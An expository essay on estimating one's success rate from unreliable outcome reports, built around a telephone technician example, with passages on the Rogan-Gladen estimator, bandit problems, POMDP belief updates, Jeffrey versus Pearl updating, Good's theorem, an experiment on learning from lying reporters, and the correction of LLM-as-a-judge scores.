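# Judging one's own success when most outcome reports are unreliable

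## The setting: actions, hidden outcomes and reports

Many agents act repeatedly without seeing whether they succeeded, and have to judge their own record by what others tell them. Take a technician who handles broadband faults by telephone. She resets each caller's line but never visits the house, and the next day the caller gets a message asking whether the fault has gone. After 100 calls, 83 customers have answered yes and 17 have answered no. She has to judge from these answers how often her resets worked.

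The reset's true success rate could be far from the roughly 83% that the reports imply. Broadband faults come and go, so a line that is still broken may seem to work when the message arrives, and some people press yes just to dismiss the question. If the reset had actually cured 20 lines, the technician's file could still look exactly as it does now.

Several fields have encountered this problem, mostly separately. Epidemiologists face it when a test for a disease is sometimes wrong, and philosophers face it when they ask how much to trust a witness's testimony. Statisticians and computer scientists study rules for choosing repeatedly among options whose outcomes are uncertain or hidden.

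It helps to distinguish four things. The action is the reset. The outcome is whether the fault has gone (a success) or not (a failure), which the technician does not see. The report is the customer's answer, either yes (favourable) or no (unfavourable). The technician's belief is the probability she assigns to success after reading the report. People confuse these in everyday language. For example, when a company gives its "success rate", it often means its share of favourable reports. The source of the report is called the reporter. Here it is the customer, but it could also be a pressure gauge or a computer program.

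### The favourable share

Four quantities describe the situation:

- the success rate, p: the probability that the action succeeds;
- the hit rate, s: the probability of a favourable report after a success;
- the false-favourable rate, f: the probability of a favourable report after a failure;
- the favourable share, q: the proportion of all reports that are favourable.

The technician sees only q, or rather an estimate of it. To get from the other three to q, note that a favourable report can come about in two ways. Either the action succeeds and the reporter passes that on, with probability s × p, or the action fails and the reporter gives a favourable report anyway, with probability f × (1 - p). Adding the two and collecting the terms in p gives

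q = sp + f(1 - p) = f + (s - f)p.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the same equation for a disease measured with error. Epidemiologists call s the sensitivity of a test and 1 - f, the chance that a healthy sample tests negative, its specificity.

Now give the technician's case definite numbers: s = 0.95, f = 0.80 and p = 0.20. Then q = 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.83. Per 100 calls, on average, this comes to:

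| | Favourable report | Unfavourable report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Failure | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

She sees only the bottom row. If she takes it at face value, she believes her success rate is 83% when it is 20%. The equation also shows that the true success rate can change the share of favourable reports by at most 15 percentage points. A technician who never cured a line would still collect 80 favourable reports in 100, and one who cured every line would collect 95.

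Developers of language models face the same choice of how to read a reported success rate when they have one model grade another's answers and publish the share marked correct. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that this share estimates how often the judge marks answers correct, and concludes that it is an unbiased estimate of true accuracy only when the judge is perfect. Strictly, an imperfect judge's two kinds of error can also cancel, but with the technician's customers this happens only at a success rate of about 94%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge that marks every answer correct, so that s and f are both 1 and the score is 100% regardless of how many answers are right.

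### What the agent wants to know

The technician may want to know whether she fixed this customer's line, how often the reset fixes lines, or whether another remedy, such as posting out a new router, would work better. Reports that are useless for answering one of these questions can be good enough for answering another.

For a single attempt, Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis's prior probability is multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Before the customer answers, the chance of a cure is 0.20. A yes has probability 0.95 if the line is cured and 0.80 if it isn't, so the products are 0.19 and 0.64, and the chance of a cure after a yes is 0.19 / 0.83, or about 23%. Counting from the table gives the same answer, since 19 of the 83 favourable reports follow a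 success. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this figure the positive predictive value of a test and gives it a separate formula from the share of positive results. The two are easy to confuse, but in the technician's case 83% of customers answer yes, while a given yes has about a 23% chance of being right.

The reset's success rate is p. Someone who knows s and f can correct the favourable share by solving the equation for p. Without s and f, collecting more reports doesn't help. With 100 customers, chance typically moves the count of yeses by about four in either direction. With 100,000 customers, chance barely affects the favourable share, but the share still differs from the success rate by 63 points.

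Comparing two actions can be easier. Suppose a new router would cure 60% of lines, and customers misreport the results of routers and resets at the same rates. The favourable share for routers is then 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.89. The real difference of 40 points shrinks to 6 in the reports, but the better action still comes out ahead. With enough reports, the technician would pick the right one without knowing how well either works.

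That depends heavily on the error rates being the same for both actions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), which is about testing changes to products built on language models, works through a case where they differ slightly. The judging model passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. A change to the product raises the true pass rate by two points, to 65%. If the judge is three points less likely to pass a good answer from the changed version, the measured pass rate falls by a quarter of a point. The measured rates then put the two versions in the wrong order, even though both are within seven points of the truth, far closer than anything the technician has. Testing on more tasks would make the measurement more precise but wouldn't correct the order.

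### How reports go wrong

The rates s and f measure how often reports are false, but not why. Four faults matter here, and they need different remedies.

Random error is the mildest kind of unreliability. A customer presses the wrong button or an instrument sticks, and the mistake is equally likely in either direction. If the technician's customers were wrong 15% of the time after both successes and failures, 29% of her reports would be favourable when the true success rate was 20%. She would somewhat overrate the reset but still know that it mostly fails.

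A bias towards good news does much more damage. In the running example, customers' reports are wrong after 5% of successes and 80% of failures. This can happen without anyone lying, if customers are being polite or a fault takes a day to appear.

Reports can also go missing. Suppose every answer is truthful, and all 20 customers with cured lines reply, but only 4 of the 80 with broken lines do. The technician then has 24 reports, 20 of them favourable, which is again 83%. The error comes from assuming that the customers who replied are representative of those who didn't, and s and f as defined above do not capture it unless one also tracks who replies.

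The last fault, errors shared by several reporters, arises only when an outcome has more than one report. Suppose three people in a house each confirm that the line is fixed. If their errors are independent, all three will confirm a failed repair with probability 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, about 51%. If they all go by the same green light on the router, the probability is 80%, the same as for one person, and the second and third confirmations add no information. Each person's s and f are the same in both cases, and only the dependence between their errors differs.

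### Choosing repeatedly

The technician has to assess the reset and also decide what to try on the next caller. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, described a simple version of this kind of problem. A player has two coins of unknown bias and n tosses, receives a dollar for every head, and must choose which coin to toss each time. Robbins states that the player wants only to collect heads and has no interest in estimating the biases or testing whether they are equal. Learning about the coins matters only as far as it helps him collect more heads.

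Problems of this form are now called bandit problems, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, describe a gambler who repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. He sees only the payout from the machine he plays, not what the others would have paid. So he has to balance exploiting the machine that has done best so far against exploring the others, one of which may be better.

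The usual measure is regret, the amount an agent forgoes by not always taking the best action. Robbins had an early form of it, which he called the loss per toss due to ignorance of the better coin. He considered the simple rule of keeping the same coin after a head and switching after a tail. In the long run, this rule loses at most about 17 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin. Choosing a coin at random and never switching can lose 50 cents per toss.

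Robbins's player sees how the coin lands and gets paid accordingly, but the technician sees only reports, which are positive too often. Her regret still depends on actual cures. If she gives 100 customers a reset when a router would have cured 60% of them, she can expect 20 cures instead of 60, a regret of 40. In the reports, she can expect 83 yeses with the reset, compared with 89 with the router.

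### Keeping track of a hidden state

A more general framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A plain Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in and a set of actions. Each action brings a reward and moves the world to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a POMDP the agent cannot see the state. Instead it receives an observation, and the probability of each possible observation depends on the action and the resulting state.

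*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the idea with the example of a robot in an office building. The robot's wheels slip, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner. If it acted only on its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks alike, so it keeps a belief state, which is a probability for each place it might be. When computed correctly, the belief state contains all the information in the robot's history that is relevant to where it is now.

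The agent revises its belief state after every action by Bayes' rule. In the compact notation of *Bridging Commonsense Reasoning and Probabilistic Planning via a Probabilistic Action Language* (2019), but with x for the state because s already means the hit rate, the update is

b′(x′) = η · O(o | x′, a) · Σₓ T(x′ | x, a) b(x).

Here b(x) is the old probability of state x, and b′(x′) is the new probability of state x′. T(x′ | x, a) is the probability that action a takes the world from x to x′. Summing T(x′ | x, a)b(x) over all old states x gives the predicted probability of x′ after the action but before any observation. O(o | x′, a) is the probability of observation o if the world has ended up in x′. The factor η rescales the new probabilities so that they add up to one.

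For the technician, the states are "cured" and "not cured", and the action is the reset. Each call concerns a new line, so the prediction for "cured" is 0.20 whatever happened on the previous call. For a yes, O is 0.95 if the line is cured (the hit rate) and 0.80 if it is not (the false-favourable rate). η is 1 / 0.83, where 0.83 is the favourable share, and the new belief in a cure is 23%, as found earlier.

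The hidden fact can also stay the same from one report to the next, so that evidence about it accumulates. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, adapts a well-known puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The agent can open a door or take a small penalty to listen, and listening points to the correct door 85% of the time. Starting from even odds, one growl on the left makes the left door 85% likely to hide the tiger, and a second makes it 97%. For the technician, the fixed hidden fact is the success rate of the reset. If she thinks the rate is equally likely to be 20% or 90%, and she knows her customers' error rates, then the probability of a yes is 0.83 at the lower rate and 0.935 at the higher one. A single yes therefore moves her belief in the higher rate from 50% to 53%.

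In this framework, listening for the tiger is an action like any other. So is sending an engineer to check a line, which costs money but can be worth it. Kaelbling and colleagues treat gathering information and pursuing the goal as a single decision problem.

Cassandra and colleagues remark that an agent which updates in this way cannot purposely delude itself into believing that it is in a good state. This depends on an assumption that Kaelbling and colleagues state explicitly, that the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model of how observations arise, so they match the true probabilities. A technician who takes her customers at their word follows the same formula, but she sets the probability of a yes at 1 after a cure and 0 after a failure. With those numbers, she becomes certain of a cure every time she hears a yes, which is 83 times in 100.

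## What a favourable report is worth when the error rates are known

The technician who takes her customers at their word puts the wrong evidence into Bayes' rule. When a customer presses yes, she uses "the line is cured" as her evidence, but she has learned only that the customer pressed yes, which happens after 95% of cures and 80% of failures.

D'Agostini (2010), in *A defense of Columbo*, makes the same distinction for witnesses in court. The probability of guilt given that something happened generally differs from the probability of guilt given testimony that it happened. He also stresses that how someone came by a fact is part of the evidence. If the technician's company gave a discount to everyone who pressed yes, a yes would be weaker evidence, because f would be higher.

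### Good reports and bad reports

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 20% chance of a cure means odds of 0.25. To update, the technician multiplies the odds by the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is after a success than after a failure:

- for a favourable report, s / f = 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19;
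- for an unfavourable report, (1 - s) / (1 - f) = 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25.

A yes therefore raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.30, which is the 23% chance found earlier. A no lowers them to about 0.06, or a 6% chance.

A bad report carries much more information than a good one. If nine people in one house answer with independent errors, and eight say yes and one says no, the technician ends up almost exactly where she started. The eight yeses multiply the odds that the line is cured by about 3.95, and the no divides them by 4. A no is so informative because cured lines hardly ever produce one. Only one failed line in five produces a no, but 16 of her 17 noes still come from broken lines.

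D'Agostini prefers base-10 logarithms of likelihood ratios, so that independent pieces of evidence can be added instead of multiplied. On that scale a yes counts for +0.07 and a no for -0.60. He estimates that people can't feel differences in belief much smaller than 0.1. If that's right, a single yes should change the technician's belief by too little for her to notice.

The outcome often matters as evidence for something else. Suppose the fault is either a scrambled setting, which a reset always cures, or a cut cable, which it never cures. If the technician could see the line working, she would know that the cable was intact. A customer's yes only multiplies the odds of a scrambled setting by 1.19. D'Agostini proves a general limit on evidence from testimony. He defines a "lie factor", λ, as the probability of the testimony if the evidence is false divided by its probability if the evidence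 is true. For a favourable report this is f / s, which is 0.84 for the technician's customers. However conclusive the evidence would be if seen directly, testimony to it can't multiply the odds by more than 1/λ. If seeing the evidence would multiply the odds by a million, hearing of it from a witness with a λ of 1 in 100 multiplies them by at most 100. He thinks that λ is higher than 1 in 100 in many practical settings.

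### Evidence that is itself uncertain

Conditioning on the report has the advantage that the evidence is certain, because the technician knows which button the customer pressed. The technician could instead update on what the report says, giving it a probability below 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* divides ordinary updating into two stages. Experience first raises the probability of some evidence to one, without any inference, and the agent then works out the consequences by Bayes' rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised this to cases where experience leaves the agent less than certain of the evidence. Trpin describes his rule, Jeffrey conditionalisation, as a common prescription for such cases. If experience moves the probability of E to r, the new probability of any hypothesis H is

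P_new(H) = r × P(H | E) + (1 - r) × P(H | not E).

Suppose the technician wants to know whether a caller will ring back within a week, and that 5% of customers with cured lines do so, compared with 60% of those with broken ones. If a yes leaves her 23% sure of a cure, Jeffrey's rule puts the chance of a second call at 47%. If it leaves her 95% sure, the rule gives 8%. The rule does not determine r. She might choose 95% because customers with cured lines press yes 95% of the time, but that confuses the probability of the report given a cure with the probability of a cure given the report. To get 23%, she has to condition on the report using the prior, s and f.

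Jeffrey's rule also assumes that she learns nothing else about a second call from whatever changed her mind about the line. A customer who presses yes out of politeness may also be less likely to complain later, in which case 47% is too high.

A stated degree of certainty is easy to misread. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, describes a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 5% of the healthy. Someone reads the result in the dark and is "80% certain" that it's positive. Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% chance of disease, while a method from Judea Pearl gives 3%.

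The 80% means different things in the two methods. In Jeffrey's rule it is the reader's final belief that the test was positive, while in Pearl's method it is the strength of the glimpse alone, which is four times as probable if the test was positive as if it was negative. Only about 6% of tests come out positive, so the glimpse raises the chance that this one did to about 20%. With 20% as the final belief, Jeffrey's rule also gives 3%.

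The technician's s and f are the kind of numbers Pearl's rule uses, because they describe the reporter and don't depend on what she believed beforehand. With them, the order of the reports doesn't matter. Jacobs notes that Jeffrey updates don't commute in general. If one report sets her belief in a cure to 60% and another sets it to 30%, she ends up at whichever figure came last. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct beliefs to a new state of affairs and Pearl's to factor in further evidence, though he admits that this guidance is vague. When the error rates are known, Pearl's rule is the fairly clear choice, since she doesn't need to bring in r from outside.

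### Correcting the favourable share

So far the technician has started from a known success rate of 20%. If she knows only the favourable share and the two error rates, she can solve q = f + (s - f)p for p:

p = (q - f) / (s - f) = (0.83 - 0.80) / (0.95 - 0.80) = 0.20.

If she cured every line, she would get 15 more yeses per 100 calls than if she cured none. She gets 3 more, so she is curing a fifth of the lines.

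Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the adjustment. The denominator, s - f, is also known as Youden's J (*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability*, 2024).

The correction can matter even with a good test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* applies it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests, or 5.3%, were positive. The test detected about 94% of infections and wrongly flagged about 3% of uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. When a condition is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false positives than true ones, because most of the people tested don't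 have the condition.

Researchers now use the same correction on automated judges. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a language model labelled pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not similar. On a calibration set of 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 87% of the similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3% of the others as similar. The correction is small because these rates are 0.84 apart. It assumes the same rates hold across all 65,704 pairs the model went on to judge, which the paper lists as a limitation.

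### Estimates below 0 and above 1

If the technician's next 100 calls bring only 78 yeses, the formula gives an estimated success rate of (0.78 - 0.80) / 0.15, or -13%. With 97 yeses, it gives 113%. The estimate is negative whenever the favourable share is below f, and above 100% whenever the share exceeds s.

Chance alone can make the estimate negative. At a true success rate of 20%, roughly one batch of 100 reports in six will contain fewer than 80 yeses. The usual remedy is to replace a negative estimate with zero, but doing so repeatedly creates a bias. A technician who never cured anyone would get estimates on both sides of zero. If she rounded the negative ones up to zero and averaged many batches of 100, she would credit herself with a success rate of about 11%. Simulations in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) show the same effect. Truncating estimates at zero overstated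 prevalence when few people had been infected and the test gave too many false positives. Without truncation, the bias never exceeded 0.2 percentage points.

An impossible estimate can also mean that the error rates are wrong. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, give the example of an Australian study of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium. The study reported only the raw rates of positive tests. Correcting those rates for the test's known errors would have given two age groups a negative prevalence. Flor and colleagues advise that in such cases it may be better not to correct until it's known whether the error rates apply. For the technician, 78 yeses in 100 could easily be chance, but 78,000 in 100,000 would show that f can't be 0.80 for these customers.

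Flor and colleagues also tested a Bayesian alternative on about a million simulated data sets. Its prior is spread evenly over all prevalences between 0 and 1, so it can't produce an impossible value, and it describes the error rates by probability distributions too. Its average error was only slightly smaller than that of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, but its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Most of the traditional intervals were too narrow and contained the true value much less often.

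The formula is of little use when the favourable share is exactly 100%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language-model judge that screened the work of automated transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing. If such a judge never raises false alarms, the corrected success rate is still 100%. If it sometimes does, the corrected rate is above 100%, which is impossible. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true failure rate.

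That would be too strong for a judge known to catch each failure independently with probability 0.2. If 20% of turns failed, such a judge would have less than a 2% chance of flagging none of 100 turns. But the paper acknowledges that the one-in-five figure counts patterns of failure rather than individual turns. A judge could miss certain patterns every time, however common they were.

### The cost in sample size

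Dividing by s - f corrects the bias, but it magnifies the noise as well. If the technician knows s and f exactly, the variance of her estimate from n reports is

q(1 - q) / (n(s - f)²).

In the running example, this variance is 0.1411 / (0.0225n), or about 6.27 / n. If she could visit the houses and see the outcomes, the variance would be p(1 - p) / n, or 0.16 / n. The first is about 39 times the second, so she needs about 3,900 reports to learn as much about her success rate as she would from 100 visits. With only 100 reports, the standard error of her estimate is 25 percentage points, so an estimate of 20% hardly distinguishes a technician who cures nobody from one who cures almost half.

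Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of reports required, because the gap is squared. In the next table, s stays at 0.95 and the true success rate at 20%, while f approaches s.

| False-favourable rate (f) | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance of a cure after a yes | Reports needed per direct observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 83% | 1.4 |
| 0.50 | 1.9 | 32% | 7.5 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% | 39 |
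| 0.90 | 1.06 | 21% | 205 |
| 0.94 | 1.01 | 20.2% | about 3,400 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 20% | no number is enough |

In the last row, customers press yes equally often whether or not the line works. The favourable share is then 95% at every success rate, the formula divides by zero, and both likelihood ratios equal 1. Reports become useful again if f rises above s. If a customer usually pressed yes when the line was broken and no when it worked, anyone who knew about the habit could learn from the reports, and the same formula would still recover p.

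These figures assume that s and f are known exactly. In practice they are usually estimated from a validation study, where researchers compare reports with true outcomes, and that adds uncertainty. In the HIV survey, the corrected prevalence of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the validation study had only 32 uninfected participants from whom to estimate the test's false positive rate. Testing more women in the survey would therefore have reduced the standard error only a little.

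An error in the assumed false-favourable rate affects the technician's estimate even more, because her gap is so narrow. If the rate is actually 0.78 instead of 0.80, a favourable share of 83% implies a success rate of 29%. If it is 0.82, the same share implies 8%. A later section covers what she can learn when she doesn't know the rates at all.

### Trusting the stated error rates only in part

Often an agent has been told the error rates and only half believes them. Suppose the company that runs the messages claims that s is 0.95 and f is only 0.10. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, work out how a rational agent could treat a claim like this. In their model, she updates by Bayes' rule as if each report came from the stated source with probability τ, her degree of trust, and otherwise from a different source with its own error rates, s₀ and f₀. The rates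 she uses are therefore

s′ = τs + (1 - τ)s₀ and f′ = τf + (1 - τ)f₀.

Suppose the technician's trust is 0.8 and she suspects that customers otherwise press yes whatever happens, so s₀ and f₀ are both 1. Then s′ is 0.96 and f′ is 0.28. The likelihood ratio of a yes drops from 9.5 to 3.4, and a yes raises her belief in a cure from 20% to 46%, instead of the 70% it would reach with full trust. A no lowers her belief as much as it would with full trust, because customers who always press yes never send one.

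Each report also changes how much she trusts the company's figures. Her trust rises when the report was more probable under those figures than under the alternative. Here one yes lowers her trust from 80% to 52%, and one no raises it to 100%.

Noor and Yang derive this rule from conditions on how an agent chooses. They start with conditions that together amount to Bayesian updating with the stated error rates. One is that if the agent would prefer an option whichever of two sources had produced a signal, she must also prefer it when she doesn't know which one did. They then drop one condition, homogeneity, and prove that an agent who satisfies the others behaves exactly as if she were updating on a mixture of two sources.

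Homogeneity means that only likelihood ratios matter. If one signal is ten times rarer than another in every possible state, the two should have the same effect on belief. Noor and Yang explain why a distrustful agent would violate this by comparing two text messages that ask for money, one from a relative and one from an acquaintance. Suppose relatives ask half the time when in need and 5% of the time otherwise, while acquaintances ask 1% and 0.1% of the time. Both requests have a likelihood ratio of 10. If there is also a 1% chance that the message comes from a scammer, who always asks, the relative's request still has a ratio of about 8.5, but the acquaintance's falls to 1.8. This is because, even when the acquaintance is in need, the request is about as likely to come from a scammer as from the acquaintance.

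The same formula fits the technician's actual customers. They behave as if 15% of answers came from a perfect reporter and the other 85% from someone who presses yes 94% of the time regardless of the line's condition. When one source is perfect and the other uninformative, s - f is the share of answers from the perfect source.

The model keeps τ and the alternative source fixed while the stated error rates vary. Noor and Yang acknowledge that trust might depend on the claim itself, and a company claiming a false-favourable rate of 0.001 could well arouse more suspicion than one claiming 0.10.

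Distrust doesn't always make an agent more cautious about good news. Noor and Yang describe a student whose advisor often gives favourable feedback, whatever the quality of the work. The student gives some weight to the possibility that unfavourable feedback is more common than it really is, so she finds criticism less surprising than she should and takes it less seriously.

The same can happen to the technician. Suppose someone correctly tells her that s is 0.95 and f is 0.80, but she thinks it equally likely that customers press buttons at random. A no then lowers her belief in a cure from 20% to 16%, when it should fall to 6%. A yes raises it to 22%, slightly less than it should. Her average belief across all her customers is 20.9%, a little above the true success rate, because her doubt weakens the effect of the rare bad reports far more than that of the common good ones.

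## When unreliable reports are worse than no reports

If the technician misjudges her customers, her beliefs about the lines will be wrong. This does harm only if it changes what she does, in which case she may fix fewer lines than if the company stopped sending the messages. That seems to conflict with a theorem in decision theory that free evidence never hurts.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent can choose an action straight away, or make a free observation and then choose. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that observing first never has lower expected utility than choosing straight away. Utility is a number for how much the agent values a result. If the technician counts a cured line as 1 and a broken one as 0, the expected utility of a remedy is her probability that it works. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, notes that Frank Ramsey had already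 found Good's result in an unpublished note, and argues that Hosiasson came close to it in a neglected 1931 paper.

The proof is short. Let P stand for the agent's probabilities, U(a, x) for the utility of action a when the world is in state x, and e for a possible observation. Choosing straight away is worth

V_now = max_a Σₓ P(x) U(a, x),

and choosing after the observation is worth

V_later = Σₑ P(e) max_a Σₓ P(x | e) U(a, x).

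Let a* be the best action at the start. An agent that made the observation and then took a* regardless would expect V_now, because averaging P(x | e) over the possible observations gives P(x). But the agent can switch whenever the observation makes another action look better. By its own estimate, switching in those cases can only help, so V_later can't be lower than V_now. The two are equal if no observation would give the agent a reason to switch.

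Good's proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, will go on doing so after the observation, and updates by Bayes' rule on exactly what it has observed. It also assumes that making the observation doesn't itself reduce the agent's utility or affect anything that the success of the actions depends on. If the technician's message prompts some customers to restart their routers, for example, asking changes the outcomes and the theorem doesn't apply. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's general conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes.

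A technician who hears a yes and updates as if she had learned that the line is cured breaks one of these premises, because she has observed only the yes. Good's result can hold even when evidence is uncertain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to agents who update by Jeffrey's rule.

But an agent can satisfy every premise and still end up worse off by listening to reports. The formula for V_later uses P both to predict how often each report will arrive and to interpret it, and both depend on s and f. If the agent has f wrong, the V_later it expects can be far from what it will get on average. A guarantee about actual results requires another premise, that the agent's probabilities for the reports are correct, and this premise fails when the agent misjudges its reporters.

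### A case where listening costs cures

Suppose a new model of router starts to fail. The reset either always cures this fault or never does, and the technician thinks the probability that it always does is 0.3. She could instead post a spare part, which cures half the lines. With no reports, she posts the part and averages 0.50 cures per line.

Now suppose that she has already tried the reset on one customer, and that this customer's answer arrives before she deals with the next. As before, s is 0.95 and f is 0.80. If she knows this, a yes raises her belief in the reset to

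(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.80) = 0.285 / 0.845 = 0.34,

and a no lowers it to 0.10. Both are below 0.5, so she posts the part whatever the customer answers. The report is worth nothing to her, but it does no harm.

If she believes the company's claim that f is only 0.10, a yes raises her belief to 0.285 / 0.355, or 0.80, and she repeats the reset. After a no she posts the part. Yeses arrive 84.5% of the time, and after a yes the reset really works only 34% of the time, so on average she gets

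0.845 × 0.337 + 0.155 × 0.5 = 0.36.

| What the technician believes | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no | Cures she expects | Cures she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.30 (no change) | 0.30 (no change) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f = 0.80 (correct) | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| f = 0.10 (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The last row agrees with Good's theorem. Before the answer arrives, she expects it to raise her chance of curing the next line from 0.50 to 0.61, and her calculation is correct given her beliefs.

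The size of her error about f matters less than whether it changes her choice. From a starting probability of 0.3, a yes justifies repeating the reset only if its likelihood ratio is above 2.33, which requires f to be below about 0.41. If she put f at 0.45, she would be badly wrong but lose nothing, because she would not repeat the reset, whereas at 0.40 she would repeat it and lose just as much as she does at 0.10.

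The same misjudgement can be harmless. Suppose she starts with a belief of 0.7 that the reset always works. Without a report she would use the reset and average 0.70. With a report, she still uses the reset after a yes and switches to the part after a no, whether she thinks f is 0.80 or 0.10. She averages 0.71 either way, so the report helps slightly even if she has f wrong.

The damage also depends on what she gives up. Starting from 0.3 again, she would lose about one cure in 100 by trusting the yes if the part cured only 35% of lines, and about 31 in 100 if it cured 70%. These figures are for a single choice after a single report. An agent that keeps choosing and listening to reports may stay with a failing action for many rounds.

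### People who know that a reporter lies

The technician in this example believed a false claim about f, but people may also misuse reports after being told the true error rates. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, tested this in two online experiments, a "discovery" study with 104 participants and a main study with 204.

Participants chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Their only information about whether a choice had paid out came from a computer-controlled reporter. Some reporters lied at random, calling wins losses and losses wins. In the main study, one reporter told the truth every time, one 75% of the time and one 50% of the time. Participants saw these figures as star ratings and had to pass a quiz on the instructions before they started. Their bonus depended on the true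 payouts, not on the reports.

The 75% reporter has an s of 0.75 and an f of 0.25, so it is three times as likely to give a favourable report after a success as after a failure. The 50% reporter has an s and an f of 0.5, so its reports carry no information and an ideal participant would ignore them.

Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that people were more likely to repeat a choice after a favourable report than after an unfavourable one, and that this effect grew with the reporter's credibility, as it should. With the truthful reporter, the odds of repeating a choice were about four times as high after a favourable report. They were about 1.6 times as high with the 75% reporter and about 1.3 times as high with the 50% reporter. The effect for the 50% reporter was only about five percentage points, but simulated participants who applied Bayes' rule with the stated credibilities showed none.

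To estimate how much this hurt participants' choices, the researchers simulated each participant using a fitted model of how that person learned. When they reran the simulations with learning from the 50% reporter switched off, the simulated participants chose the better machine more often. This suggests that participants would have done better with no reports on those trials, but the evidence is indirect because nobody in the experiment went without reports.

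People may have been using Bayes' rule with a wrong error rate, like the technician who believes that f is 0.10. Vidal-Perez and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model with the credibilities as free parameters. According to the fit, participants treated the 50% reporter as if it were right about 58% of the time. In the main study, this model fitted individual participants about as well as the researchers' non-Bayesian alternative. But people reacted more strongly to the truthful reporter than the model predicted, especially when the report just before, on the same pair of machines, had come from the 50% reporter.

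The discovery study gave a different result for the useless reporter. It used four reporters, who told the truth 50%, 70%, 85% and 100% of the time, and participants dealt with one pair of machines at a time instead of three pairs mixed together. Overall, they were no more likely to repeat a choice after a favourable report from the 50% reporter than after an unfavourable one. Vidal-Perez and colleagues suggest that keeping track of three pairs made it harder for people in the main study to filter out useless reports. They also acknowledge never telling participants that a reporter who lies half the time is equivalent to a random one.

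### Favouring good news

In both studies people learned more from favourable reports than from unfavourable ones, a pattern known as positivity bias. For the main study, the researchers estimated how far each kind of report moved a participant towards or away from choosing the same machine again:

| How often the reporter tells the truth | Weight of a favourable report | Weight of an unfavourable report | Relative bias |
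|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | -0.03 | 0.39 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 1.83 | 1.25 | 0.17 |

The relative bias is the difference between the two weights divided by their combined size. It is calculated for each participant and then averaged, so it can't be calculated directly from the other columns. For the two reporters who sometimes lied, the weight of an unfavourable report can't be distinguished from zero. Vidal-Perez and colleagues had expected something like this, because a participant who knows that a reporter lies can believe the reporter's good news and dismiss the bad news as a lie.

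This habit would be a serious problem for the technician. The reporters in the experiment lied equally in both directions, so good and bad reports were equally strong evidence, but one no from her customers counts as much as about eight yeses.

It's less clear whether the bias gets worse as reporters become less reliable. In the main study, the relative bias got worse, but the plain difference between the weights was about the same for all three reporters. In the discovery study, that difference also varied with credibility. It was largest for the 70% reporter, and there was no clear bias for the truthful one.

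In a review published by *eLife*, a reviewer of Vidal-Perez and colleagues doubted that the data could show whether positivity bias grows as reporters become less reliable. People learn more from truthful reporters overall, so a constant difference between the weights they give good and bad reports is divided by a larger total, and the relative bias falls automatically. The reviewer also pointed to perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever the report. Someone who mostly sticks with earlier choices will seem to follow good reports and disregard bad ones. When the researchers simulated people with this tendency and no positivity bias, the relative bias was again higher for the less reliable reporters, though by less than in the real data. The reviewer suggested an experiment that sometimes gives people a report when they haven't made a choice. Vidal-Perez and colleagues now describe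 their evidence for a growing bias as equivocal, which seems right.

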